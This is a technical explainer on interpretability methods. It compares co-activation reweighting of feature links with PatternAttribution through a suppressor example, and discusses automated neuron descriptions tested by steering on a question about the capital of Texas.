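Scores for links depend on the input, but we can also compute a link from the weights alone. It is the dot product of the vector that one feature writes into the residual stream and the vector that a later feature uses to read from it. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work did this for learned features and found that interference cluttered the results.

Interference is hard to avoid when a model has more features than the stream has coordinates, because the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in absolute value. But if a feature has 100,000 possible sources, its accidental links would have a combined norm of about 5, compared with 1 for a single strong link. Most of these links have little effect if the features they connect are rarely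 active together.

The Anthropic researchers therefore reweighted the links by how the features activate together. A simple version of this idea, for a source s, a target t and a weight V, is

V · E[as·at] / E[at]

where as and at are the activations and E is the average over a dataset. If two sources have the same weight but only one is ever active together with the target, the other gets zero.

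The formula above resembles a pattern because both combine weights with statistics from data. It is closer to PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weight by the pattern, because both give zero to a connection whose weight is zero. But a pattern uses covariance, which ignores average activations, while co-activation includes them. For example, a source whose activation is constant has no covariance with the target, but the formula still gives it credit.

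The difference is clearest for a suppressor, such as x2 in a neuron that computes x1 − x2, where x1 = y + e and x2 = e. In this example, y and e are independent and equally often 0 or 2. These values are nonnegative because the activations of learned features usually are. PatternAttribution's average shares for x1 and x2 are in proportion to (1, 0), but the co-activation formula gives (3, −1), so the suppressor keeps a substantial link.

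Reweighting by co-activation is a weight-activation product averaged over a dataset, with more weight on inputs that strongly activate the target. It removes links that are never used but doesn't separate signal from distractor. Someone tracing a mechanism may not want that separation, because the target feature depends on the suppressor.

### What activates a neuron and what it changes

We can describe a neuron by the text that activates it or by its effect on the output. The first description is like a pattern, because it identifies what varies with the neuron's activation. Direct logit attribution gives the second by showing which tokens the neuron's output vector promotes.

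Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of the first kind. A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations was selected. This procedure doesn't measure how the neuron affects the output, so they tested that separately by steering, which here means multiplying activations by a chosen number.

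One of their questions asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons with high scores. From these, the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, although its neurons respond to states and had high scores.

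The researchers chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, which makes it easier to find an effect and can push activations far outside their normal range. They tested a single neuron with milder multipliers, between 0 and 2. According to its description, the neuron responds to the word "is" when the text is about state capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

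The description predicts when this neuron is active, which is useful for monitoring, but it omits the neuron's effect on the choice between a capital and its state. Another neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'", yet Arora and colleagues placed it in the group that promotes "Austin". Someone searching the descriptions for Texas or its capital would have missed it.
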